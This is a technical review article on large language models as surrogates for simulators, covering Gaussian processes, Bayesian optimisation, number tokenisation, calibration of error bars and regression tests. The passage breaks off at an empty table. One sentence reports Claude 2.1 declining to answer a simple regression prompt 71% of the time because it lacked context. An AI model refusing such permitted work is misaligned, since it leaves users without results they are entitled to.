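# Large language models as surrogate models: replacing simulators, guiding optimisation and predicting numbers from a prompt

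## What a surrogate model does and where a language model can stand in for it

A surrogate model approximates a simulation or experiment that takes much more time or money to run. Engineers and scientists fit one to a small set of real results, then use it to estimate the results for untried inputs. The practice is decades old, and the usual surrogates are statistical models and small neural networks. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried large language models, which are general-purpose neural networks trained on huge quantities of text to predict how a text continues. The researchers write the data into the prompt as words and digits, and the model's continuation is the estimate.

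### Simulators and their stand-ins

A simulator is a program that computes the behaviour of a system from its inputs. For example, it might compute lift and drag from the shape of a wing and the speed of the air. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) mentions climate models, aerodynamics and nuclear reactors, all fields where physical experiments would be costly, dangerous or impossible. A single run can take minutes to days on a high-performance computer, which becomes a problem when a job needs thousands of runs, such as finding the best design or working out which inputs matter most.

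*How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (Krüger, Materne and colleagues, 2026) describes each design of a gas turbine combustor by six numbers, such as the diameter of the tube where fuel and air mix. The simulation returns three numbers, which measure how unevenly the fuel mixes, how much pressure the system loses, and whether the flame tends towards instability. Simulating one design takes about 96 core hours (96 hours on one processor core, or one hour on 96). The team trained three small neural networks on 1,000 simulated designs, checked the predictions against another 295, and then used the networks to predict the results for 250,000 new designs. Simulating those would have taken about 24 million core hours.

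A surrogate can be far faster than the simulator it replaces. *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (2026) describes a simulation that takes about 12 hours and a neural-network surrogate for it that answers in about a quarter of a second. But training the network took 4,804 simulated configurations, and many projects can run only ten or twenty. A language model looks most attractive when so few runs are available.

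In the usual procedure, as Collins and colleagues describe it, the analyst picks inputs spread evenly over the allowed range, runs the simulator at each, fits a model to the resulting pairs, and tests it on runs held back from the fitting. If the errors are too large, the analyst changes the model or runs the simulator more times. These surrogates, also called emulators, metamodels or response surfaces, treat the simulator as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. A surrogate reproduces its simulator's errors and adds its own, so *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends going back to the full simulator whenever a prediction falls outside the range of the training data.

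### The Gaussian process

The standard surrogate for simulators that are slow to run is the Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Before any data are collected, it assigns a probability to every possible curve, and the analyst's settings determine whether smooth or jagged curves are more probable. Each observation then rules out the curves that don't pass through it. The remaining curves lie close together near the observed points and spread apart between and beyond them. Their average is the prediction, and their spread measures its uncertainty.

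The formal definition is short. For any finite set of inputs, the outputs follow a joint normal distribution, with a mean $m$ and a covariance that a function $k(x, x')$, the kernel, supplies for each pair of inputs. Usually the kernel is large for inputs that lie close together and shrinks with distance. Given observed outputs $\mathbf{y}$, the prediction at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\mu(x_*) = m + \mathbf{k}_*^{\top} K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m), \qquad \sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top} K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*,$$

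where $K$ holds the covariances among the observed inputs and $\mathbf{k}_*$ those between the observed inputs and the new one. With a single observation this becomes easy to read. If the new point has correlation 0.9 with the observed one, the prediction moves 90% of the way from $m$ to the observed value, and the standard deviation falls to about 44% of what it was. At correlation 0.1 the prediction hardly moves and the uncertainty hardly shrinks.

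The formula for the variance does not include the observed values $\mathbf{y}$. Once the kernel is fixed, the width of the error bar depends only on where the runs were, and another run can never widen it. In practice analysts estimate the kernel's settings from the data, so the values do have some indirect influence. With a language model, by contrast, another run may widen the error bar. The main drawback of the GP is that its computation grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the data multiplies it by eight. A common alternative is the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and uses their spread as a rougher error bar.

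### Bayesian optimisation

Often nobody needs the simulator's output everywhere. They need the input that gives the best output, in as few runs as possible. Bayesian optimisation is a search built for this, and Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, sets out the loop:

1. Run the simulator at a few spread-out inputs.
2. Fit the surrogate, nearly always a GP, to every result so far.
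3. Score candidate inputs with an acquisition function, a rule that combines the surrogate's prediction and its uncertainty into one number.
4. Run the simulator at the candidate with the best score.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

Frazier says a typical problem has at most 20 inputs and a budget of no more than a few hundred runs. The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting zero when it would not. A simpler one for minimisation is the lower confidence bound $\mu - \kappa\sigma$. As *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains, a small $\kappa$ keeps the search near points that already look good, and a large one moves it into unexplored regions.

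Take $\kappa = 2$, so that the score is the mean minus two standard deviations and the lowest score wins.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| B | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| B with a wrong deviation | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The search tries B, despite its worse prediction, because its score of 0.45 is lower than A's 0.93. A will return something very close to 0.95, so we would learn almost nothing from running it. B has about a 37% chance of coming in below 0.95, under a normal distribution with its mean and deviation. If the surrogate wrongly gave B a deviation of 0.01 with the same mean, B's score would be 1.03 and the search would try A instead. No measure of the means' accuracy would detect this error, because the means are unchanged. If the good region was around B, the search might never find it.

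When a surrogate guides optimisation, its uncertainty matters as much as its accuracy. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) points out that many different functions fit the data equally well after only a few runs, so the optimiser needs both a best guess and a measure of how uncertain it is.

It is less clear how accurate the error bars need to be. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021) found that correcting them during the search led to better optima in fewer steps. But *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) found that multiplying every standard deviation by a constant changed the final result little, and that the type of surrogate mattered more. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compared fifteen surrogates and found that, on every benchmark, those with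 worse error bars tended, if anything, to finish closer to the optimum.

The worked example probably explains part of this. If both standard deviations shrink by the same factor, B still wins until they fall to about 17% of their proper size. The damage in the example came from an error bar that was wrong for one candidate relative to the other. Multiplying every error bar by a constant tests uniform overconfidence, which is a milder fault.

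### Evolutionary search with a surrogate

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, produce offspring by mixing and randomly altering them, retain the better ones and repeat. This can take thousands of evaluations, so surrogate-assisted versions use a fast model to choose which offspring to simulate. The surrogate only filters candidates that the evolutionary search has already produced, which *A new Taxonomy of Continuous Global Optimization Algorithms* (2018) treats as the main difference from methods that look for the optimum on the surrogate itself.

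Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, describe the simplest scheme, pre-selection. For each offspring, the surrogate predicts only whether it will beat its parent, which requires no error bar. If the prediction is no, the algorithm discards the offspring without running the simulator. If it is yes, the simulator evaluates the offspring, which replaces its parent only if it is actually better.

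To see how accurate a surrogate must be, the three researchers built a fake one that looked up the right answer and then flipped it with a chosen probability. At 50% accuracy, which is chance level, pre-selection did no better than using no surrogate, and it improved as accuracy rose. They also tried evolving the population for 30 generations on the surrogate alone between real evaluations. At 50% accuracy this was mostly worse than using no surrogate, but at about 57% or more it was usually the best scheme they tested. Relying more heavily on the surrogate increases both the possible gain from a good one and the possible harm from a bad one.

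### The roles open to a language model

The most direct use is to replace the simulator entirely. Someone describes the input in a prompt, perhaps with the program's source code, and takes the model's number as the answer. No later step catches errors, so the model's predictions have to be accurate.

A language model can also be the surrogate inside a search. *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Astorga and colleagues, 2024) uses one this way to tune hyperparameters, the settings of a machine-learning model that are chosen before training. *Large Language Models as Surrogate Models in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hao, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) uses one to predict the value of each offspring, or simply whether it is good or bad. Because the search keeps checking candidates with the real simulator, a bad prediction can waste a run or pass over a good candidate, but it does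 not end up as a false final answer.

A language model can also work alongside a conventional surrogate or the simulator, which supplies the numbers. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the variants. In some, the model does one fixed job, such as designing the kernel or proposing candidates. In the paper's own method, the model runs the whole search, calls a Bayesian optimisation program as a tool, and may override that program's suggestions. The paper also covers methods in which the model reads the search history and names the next point to try. These methods make no explicit prediction, so their accuracy and calibration can't be measured. In practice the roles can overlap. Liu and colleagues' system uses one model to choose the starting points, predict scores and propose new candidates.

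The main attraction of a language model as a surrogate is its prior knowledge. A GP works from the numbers alone unless someone builds domain knowledge into it by hand, which is difficult and rare. A language model's prompt can state that a column holds learning rates, and its training text contained a great deal about learning rates. However, nobody can inspect this knowledge the way they can inspect a GP's kernel. Querying a language model also takes much more compute than querying a GP, though this hardly matters next to a simulation that takes 96 core hours.

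### Prompting, fine-tuning and two meanings of "zero-shot"

Most of these methods use prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts everything specific to the task in the prompt, often including observed input-output pairs, called in-context examples. Fine-tuning trains the weights further on examples of the task. It needs more data and makes the language model more like a conventional surrogate, since both are then fitted to the simulator's runs.

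Papers use "zero-shot" in two senses. Liu and colleagues use it for their choice of starting points, when no run has happened yet and the prompt holds no observed results. Hao and colleagues use it to mean that nobody trained the model for the task, although each of their prompts lists past evaluations with their values. Success without observed results has to come from what the model learned in training, but if the prompt holds forty past results, success might come from those results alone, as it would for any regression method.

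### How to read the scores

Two measures grade the predictions. NRMSE is the root mean squared error divided by the range of the true values, and lower is better. If the true values run from 20 to 70 and the root mean squared error is 5, NRMSE is 0.1. One extreme true value stretches the range and can make mediocre predictions look excellent. R-squared compares the squared errors with those of a trivial rule that always guesses the average:

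$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

A perfect predictor scores 1 and the trivial rule scores 0. Anything worse than guessing the average is negative.

Regret is the gap between the best value a search has found so far and the best value possible. Liu and colleagues rescale it so that 0 is the best known score and 1 the worst. Theorists often use cumulative regret instead, which adds up the shortfall of every query, and the two measures can differ greatly. *HapBO* (2026), a method that turns an expert's written hints into a guide for the search, proves this with an example that has only two candidates. A search that has tried the better candidate but keeps returning to the other has zero regret by the best-found measure, while its cumulative regret grows with almost every query. *HapBO* is designed for campaigns of 8 to 30 queries, where users care about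 the best result rather than the average one.

Calibration is agreement between stated uncertainty and actual error. A calibrated surrogate's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, and if errors are normally distributed, about 68% of true values should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. These rates are averages over many predictions, so they can hide local faults. If the interval at B is far too narrow, as in the worked example, slightly wide intervals elsewhere may still bring the average to 90%.

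### What each kind of study can show

Tests on known functions measure accuracy most cleanly. For example, *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) draws its functions from Gaussian processes (GPs), so a GP with the matching kernel gives a reference that is very hard to beat. But these functions have no names or units, so the language model can't use its background knowledge, which is why people want to use one. Prompt experiments keep the data fixed and change only the wording, the order or the way of asking, so any shift in the output must come from the prompt.

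Benchmarks on real data include names again, which raises the risk of contamination, meaning that the test data or close copies may appear in the model's training text. Liu and colleagues added three private datasets and two synthetic ones to their tests for this reason. Time-series forecasting can partly avoid the problem, since researchers can test on values recorded after the model's training ended. Predicting a program's output is the closest task to replacing a simulator, and researchers can always get the right answer by running the program.

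Optimisation runs measure what a practitioner wants, which is a good result from few evaluations. They are also the hardest to interpret, because the final regret depends on the starting points, the candidate generator and the acquisition function as well as the surrogate. A language model that makes good first guesses can win such a comparison even if it is a poor surrogate.

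## How a language model produces a number and an error bar

A language model reads and writes numbers the same way as words, using tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. An analyst can read a number from the tokens the model writes and derive an error bar from their probabilities.

### From data to text and back

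Suppose a simulator returned 0.15 for the input 0.10 and 0.62 for the input 0.90, and the analyst wants an estimate at 0.40. A bare prompt needs only three lines:

```
0.10, 0.15
0.90, 0.62
0.40,
```

The model continues the last line, and a short program reads the digits up to the line break. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, discard any continuation that isn't a number and sample again. When they compared ways of punctuating the list, leaving out the separator between pairs gave the worst predictions. Longer formats such as "x=0.10, y=0.15" used more tokens and predicted no better.

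Researchers disagree about whether to rescale the outputs before putting them in the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMTime, which forecasts a time series by having the model continue a list of past values. LLMTime rescales the values so that a chosen percentile of them equals 1, then drops the decimal point, which is redundant at a fixed precision. Scaling by a percentile instead of the maximum leaves a few numbers in the prompt with an extra digit, which gives the model a pattern to follow when it has to predict a value larger than any in the prompt.

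Requeima and colleagues do not rescale the values, because the scale carries information. A model has probably seen many prices with two decimals, for example. But in their tests, predictions got worse as the outputs covered a wider range or went below zero, since the model then had more characters to get right. Changing units, say from pascals to bar, can shorten the numbers while keeping them meaningful.

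### How tokenisers split numbers

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, often splits numbers in odd places. GPT-3's tokeniser splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change the whole split. Gruver and colleagues put spaces between the digits, which forced one token per digit and improved GPT-3's forecasts. The same spaces made LLaMA-2's forecasts worse, as its tokeniser already separates digits.

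Models still differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The units digit has its own token in the first number but shares one with the tens digit in the second, so the model must work out the length of each number before it can line up their digits.

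The way digits are grouped into tokens has a measurable effect on arithmetic. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that GPT models made stereotyped errors when digits were grouped from the left but not when they were grouped from the right. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites gains of up to 20% in integer arithmetic from adding commas every three digits from the right. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a single-digit model writes 347 in three steps and can leave the later digits to later steps, whereas a model with a token for 347 has to choose all three digits at once. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) likewise found single digits the better of two schemes that spread a number over several tokens. Developers keep the longer tokens because they shorten sequences, which makes the model cheaper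 and faster to run, as *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) explains.

Most of this evidence concerns sums, but a surrogate's prompt usually contains decimals of fixed precision. Grouping digits from the left should do less harm to these decimals, since the first digit after the point is always the tenths digit. The bigger problem for a surrogate is that a model with three-digit tokens chooses among about a thousand options in one step, which makes its probabilities harder to collect.

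### From digit probabilities to a density

Suppose the model is certain to begin its answer with "0." and writes one digit at a time. It gives 3 a probability of 0.6 as the next digit, and after a 3 it gives 7 a probability of 0.5. The probability that the answer begins with 0.37 is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This is the probability mass of the interval from 0.37 up to 0.38, because every number in it begins with 0.37. The interval is 0.01 wide, so the density is 0.3 / 0.01 = 30.

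With $n$ decimal digits $d_1, \dots, d_n$ the same step gives

$$p(y) = 10^{n}\, P(d_1)\, P(d_2 \mid d_1) \cdots P(d_n \mid d_1, \dots, d_{n-1}),$$

for every $y$ that begins with those digits. The formula spreads the mass evenly within each interval. A third digit would change the density only if the model preferred some third digits to others. If the analyst had divided the outputs by 100 beforehand, the interval in the original units would run from 37 to 38, and the density would be 0.3.

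A density lets researchers score a language model and a GP on the same scale. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative of the logarithm of the density at the true value. Lower is better. If the true value in the example falls between 0.37 and 0.38, the score is −3.4. A model that spread its probability evenly from 0 to 1 would score 0.

Numbers of different lengths complicate the calculation. If the model writes 1 with probability 0.9 and then 2 with probability 0.8, the product, 0.72, is the probability of all numbers that start with 12, including 120 and 1,200. Requeima and colleagues therefore end every number in the prompt with a marker such as a line break and include the marker's probability. If the marker follows 12 with probability 0.5, the probability of 12 itself is 0.36. The result is still approximate, because the model might write a value of 12.4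 in full or round it to 12. The team drew 1,000 samples at each test location, and the histograms looked much like the calculated densities.

This construction can represent distributions that a single Gaussian can't. For example, a simulator's output might be about 0.2 or about 0.8, equally often, depending on a condition that nobody recorded. A Gaussian fitted to those results peaks at 0.5, a value the simulator never returns. A digit-by-digit model can give half its probability to a first digit of 2 and half to 8. Its distribution can also be skewed, or give no probability to values below zero for a quantity that is never negative. Gruver and colleagues tested this by training a small digit-by-digit model on 200 samples from each of several distributions, including skewed and heavy-tailed ones. It matched or beat standard tools such as mixtures of Gaussians.

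Each extra digit adds resolution but also adds options to learn. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, worked out the trade-off for a model trained on $N$ samples from a smooth density $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1, using $k$ binary digits:

$$\text{expected squared error} \approx \frac{4^{-k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy + \frac{2^k}{N}.$$

The first term shrinks as the intervals get narrower, and the second grows because fewer samples land in each. For 16,384 samples from a bell-shaped density, about five binary digits (32 intervals) worked best. With only 1,024 samples and more than nine digits, the small trained decoder did much better than the formula predicts, probably because it tends to learn smooth shapes and ignores some of the noise. The second term doesn't apply directly to a prompted model, which gets no such training, but the first does, because two decimals can't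 distinguish 0.371 from 0.379.

### Picking one value, and the problem of distance

An analyst who wants a single prediction has to choose one from the distribution. The mean minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. Song and Bahri warn that a language model always has a tiny chance of writing a huge number. If 99 samples equal 12 and one equals 12,000, the mean is about 132 but the median is still 12. The median is therefore the safer choice.

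A deeper problem is that the training loss ignores how far a wrong number is from the correct one. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the correct answer is 0.37, and two models each give the first digit 3 a probability of 0.1. The first model puts the remaining 0.9 on the digit 4, and the second puts it on 9. Both incur a loss of 2.3 on that digit, although the first model's likely answer is off by about 0.1 and the second's by about 0.6. Su and Lease (2026) make the same point in *RELISH* with a target of 1.0. Squared error is lower for a guess of 0.9 than for one of 0.1, while cross-entropy counts both only as wrong tokens.

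Song and Bahri reply that this matters less than it seems. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and a model with the right frequencies also has the right mean and median. The small decoders they trained with cross-entropy did as well on standard regression tasks as networks trained on squared error. Su and Lease accept that large-scale training can close the gap but say that it takes huge proprietary datasets. Both positions can be right, because a model with enough data on the task learns which digits are close in value, while a prompted surrogate may see only ten runs and has to rely on what it learned about the distance between numbers from ordinary text.

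The simplest remedy needs no further training. The analyst draws several samples and averages them, or picks the value that minimises the expected error, instead of taking the most probable string of digits. The other remedies change the training. One version of fine-tuning minimises the squared gap between the target and the mean of the model's distribution. The Number Token Loss similarly treats number tokens as continuous values. xVal represents each number as a single token with a continuous value, which helps with interpolation, but *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* notes that it loses the exact digits. Other researchers attach a regression head, which outputs a number directly, or use reinforcement learning to reward small errors.

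### Three ways to get an error bar

**Token probabilities.** The full density gives an error bar directly, but computing it means following every plausible branch of digits. Lei and Cooper use a shortcut, the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the most likely answer. For the digits 3 and 7 above, the matching confidence is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.55$. This needs only one answer, but it has no units and doesn't reflect how far apart the plausible answers are. A model that splits its probability equally between 0.49 and 0.51 has a confidence of 0.71, and so does one that splits it equally between 0.10 and 0.90, but their standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.40. An acquisition function that used this confidence as a standard deviation would explore the wrong places.

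In repeated sampling, the analyst asks the model the same question many times and measures the spread of the answers. The spread is in the same units as the prediction, but each sample requires a full answer, and an estimate from few samples is noisy. Even for a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from 20 samples is typically off by about 16%. This error differs between candidates, so it can change which one the search picks.

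Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to avoid this computation by training small networks, called probes, to estimate the distribution from Llama-2-7B's internal activations before it had written any digit. On synthetic series, the probe predicted the next value about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples, and its 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's own samples. On real series from datasets that the probe had not seen in training, the intervals contained 82% of the samples, or 68% when the probe was trained only on synthetic data. These percentages measure how well the probe imitates the language model, not how often the intervals contain the true value.

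**Stated uncertainty.** The analyst can also simply ask for a 90% interval, which works with any chatbot. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, did so for questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with the answer as a power of ten. Intervals that should have contained the truth 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time, averaged over several small commercial models. For GPT-4o-mini the team also built intervals from token probabilities:

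| Requested coverage | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage of token-probability intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed how often the model's stated intervals contained the true value. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it had access to only part of its own distribution, without the tails. Intervals derived from token probabilities had better coverage, although at the 90% level they scored worse on a measure that also penalises wide intervals. The prompts contained no observed data, so these results may not apply to a surrogate that is given the results of twenty runs.

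Most comparisons on multiple-choice questions also favour token probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested 23 model variants and found that token probabilities were the best calibrated overall, followed by repeated sampling. Asking the model to express its confidence in words alongside the answer raised the average calibration error of the token probabilities from 0.11 to 0.28. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites findings that stated confidence is usually between 80% and 100%, and usually a multiple of five.

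Stated distributions do sometimes work better. *Hearsay or Fact?* also cites a study in which they came closer to the real spread of human opinion than token probabilities did. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B gave very few different answers when repeatedly asked to name one flight destination, but returned 34 or 35 destinations when asked once for a whole distribution. A narrow spread across samples may therefore reflect the model's tendency to repeat its most probable answer more than its certainty.

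Training a language model further to make it a chatbot may also make its error bars less reliable. Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-4 was worse calibrated than GPT-3 and attributed this to methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the stated intervals with conformal prediction. They measured how far the truth fell outside each interval on a set of held-out questions, then widened every new interval by one margin large enough to reach the requested coverage. This brought coverage close to nominal for every model. The method has two drawbacks for a surrogate. By their formula, a 99% interval needs at least 99 held-out cases and a 90% interval needs nine, which is a lot when the budget is twenty runs. Also, because the margin is the same everywhere, ranking candidates by the lower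 end of their intervals gives the same order before and after the correction, so a search that uses this ranking makes the same choices.

### One point at a time, or all at once

An analyst usually wants predictions at many inputs. The simplest approach, pointwise querying, asks about each in a separate prompt, so the joint probability is a product of independent terms:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid x_1, \dots, x_m, D) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x_j, D),$$

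where $D$ is the observed data. In joint querying, the model answers in sequence, and each answer depends on the ones before it:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid x_1, \dots, x_m, D) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x_1, \dots, x_m, D).$$

Requeima and colleagues put each answer into the prompt as if it were another observation, whereas Lei and Cooper have the model write the whole list in one go.

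Joint answering adds the correlation between points. Suppose two designs each have a predicted standard deviation of 0.1, and the analyst wants to know which is better. If the errors are independent, the difference between the designs has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, because whatever raises one design also raises the other, the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.045, so a smaller gap between the predicted means can indicate which design is better. Pointwise answers can't distinguish these cases or give the uncertainty of a total or an average over many inputs.

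When a language model predicts several outputs in sequence, their joint distribution generally depends on the order of the inputs, so the model's answers don't define a single consistent distribution over functions. A Gaussian process gives the same joint distribution in any order, and multiplying a language model's pointwise predictions also gives a consistent distribution. Requeima and colleagues tried ten random orders and found that the results varied little, and that every order gave the true values a higher likelihood than pointwise querying did. Sequential querying was slower, taking 170 seconds rather than 81 for 40 inputs with ten observed points, using Llama-2-7B on one graphics card. Lei and Cooper found that joint answers also followed the observed data less faithfully.

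### LLM Processes

Requeima and colleagues' LLM Process takes observed input-output pairs and, optionally, a written description of the problem, and returns a distribution over the outputs at any inputs the user chooses. It uses only prompting, and is named after stochastic processes, the mathematical family that includes the GP. For each target, it sorts the observed points so that the nearest come last, which worked better than random or sequential order in the team's tests.

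The main numerical comparison used 12 one-dimensional functions, with between 5 and 75 noisy observations of each. Mixtral-8×7B, an open-weight model, had a lower negative log-likelihood than a GP on 10 of the 12 and an equal or lower mean absolute error on 8. The GP used a kernel that assumes smooth functions, with settings fitted to the data, which is a reasonable baseline but not the strongest possible. The language model reduced error the most, relative to the GP, on simple curves such as straight lines and exponentials, and the GP was more accurate on sine waves and the sigmoid.

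They also used Llama-2-7B to compare the pointwise version with an earlier prompting method by Vacareanu and colleagues, which asks for a single number. The LLM Process was closer to the truth in 78 of 100 trials, with an average error of 0.84 against 3.14. The team credits sorting the data and taking the median of many samples. On London temperatures recorded after Llama-2's release, LLM Processes also beat LLMTime, and the lead grew when the researchers removed some of the past values.

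The main reason to use a language model for prediction is that it can use a text description as well as data, and the experiments with text test this most directly. Llama-3-70B received the same two data points under different descriptions. When the text described daily temperatures in Montreal in January, about half of the predicted probability lay below zero, while for May it lay above zero. For a company's share price, all the probability stayed positive, and when told that the price goes to zero on day 30, the model predicted zero for that day. The text didn't always outweigh the data. For monthly rainfall in San Diego, the predicted seasonal trend was right, but the median stayed too close to the two given points.

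In another experiment, the model predicted American house prices from ten example houses. Adding columns of numbers, such as income and floor area, improved the predictions only when the columns were labelled, so the gain must have come from what the model already associated with those labels. The researchers could not rule out that some of the housing data had appeared in the training text. The prompt's maximum length also limits how much data an LLM Process can use.

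### Is the model doing Bayesian inference?

Researchers have proposed two broad explanations of how a network with fixed weights can learn a function from examples in a prompt. In the Bayesian explanation, training exposes the model to many kinds of task, and its prediction averages over the tasks that remain plausible given the examples. In the regression explanation, the network's layers fit a function to the examples. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* summarises work showing that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can implement linear regression in this way, and that the process resembles gradient descent and kernel regression, which averages the known outputs and gives more weight to those from nearby inputs.

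A Bayesian learner and a kernel regression can return identical predictions, because a GP's mean, like a kernel regression's prediction, is a weighted combination of observed outputs. But the Bayesian account also includes a claim about uncertainty, which Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found a way to test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

Their test uses the martingale property, which applies to data whose order carries no information. Take a coin that has landed heads in three of four tosses. A Bayesian who initially considers every bias equally likely gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Now suppose the Bayesian makes up the next toss from that belief. If the invented toss is heads, the probability rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/7. The average is

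$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

exactly where it started. Invented data contain no new information, so on average they can't move the prediction. Formally, for every $k$,

$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n),$$

where the right-hand side averages over whatever the model generates in between. Every Bayesian learner satisfies this for such data, so a model that violates it isn't one.

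Falck and colleagues had six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, continue sequences of coin tosses, draws from a normal distribution, and short text records of patients' symptoms and diseases. They compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian model. With 50 coin tosses in the prompt and 25 generated, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent with 100 generated. In the main test on the normal data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records. In the coin experiment, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian model's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data.

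The property also helps an analyst interpret an error bar by separating the uncertainty that more data would remove from the noise that would remain. A simulator that always returns the same output for the same input has no noise, so more data should be able to remove all of a surrogate's uncertainty. When the property fails, an analyst can't use the spread of a language model's answers to make this separation.

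Later work qualifies this conclusion. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that violations of the martingale property rule out exact Bayesian inference, but that a model's predictions can still stay close to a Bayesian's. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers drawn separately removed most of the drift. The researchers note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. The probabilities could also settle because the model copies its own earlier answers. Choosing among a few options is also much simpler than making a prediction on a continuous scale.

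For a surrogate, the risk depends on how many answers the model generates in sequence. Falck and colleagues note that a small chance of a lapse at each step adds up. At 1% per step, a sequence of 40 predictions has a 33% chance of at least one lapse, and the model then treats that lapse as data in every later prediction. Querying the model separately at each point avoids this but loses the correlations between points.

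## Tests on functions whose true values are known

When researchers write the function themselves, they know the correct output at every input. A language model can't have memorised the data, because each test uses freshly drawn numbers, although it may have seen the formula. The researchers can also calculate the smallest average error that any method could achieve. If they add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the outputs, even someone who knew the function exactly would miss the noisy values by about $0.8\sigma$ on average, so a method with an error close to that has little room to improve.

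These functions are much simpler than most simulators. The main tests below use at most ten inputs, whereas a real simulator may have dozens, and its output may jump suddenly or its runs may fail. The studies also score only the predicted values, not the error bars.

### Linear and non-linear formulas

In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) made the first broad claim that language models can do regression from examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning. They gave each of 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 50 input-output pairs and asked for the output at one new input. They repeated every test on 100 random datasets, added no noise, and rounded the numbers to two decimals. They told the models to reply with only the number. Most did, but in a side test Claude 2.1 gave no valid answer to the simplest problem 71% of the time, usually because it declined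 to estimate a number without context.

The simplest functions were weighted sums of one to three inputs, with random weights between 0 and 100. When only one of three inputs mattered, the mean absolute error was 0.12 for linear regression, 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus, 2.26 for GPT-4, 2.58 for gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and 5.32 for a random forest. Rounding probably explains the error of 0.12 for linear regression. It shifts an input by 0.0025 on average, and the average weight is 50, so no method could do much better. Claude recovered the function almost exactly from its examples, though it did less well when more inputs mattered.

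For non-linear problems, the team used three standard benchmark functions devised by the statistician Jerome Friedman, five formulas of their own, and the outputs of two neural networks with random weights. The table gives average ranks among roughly 50 methods, where 1 is best.

| Method | Linear | Friedman | New formulas | Random networks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
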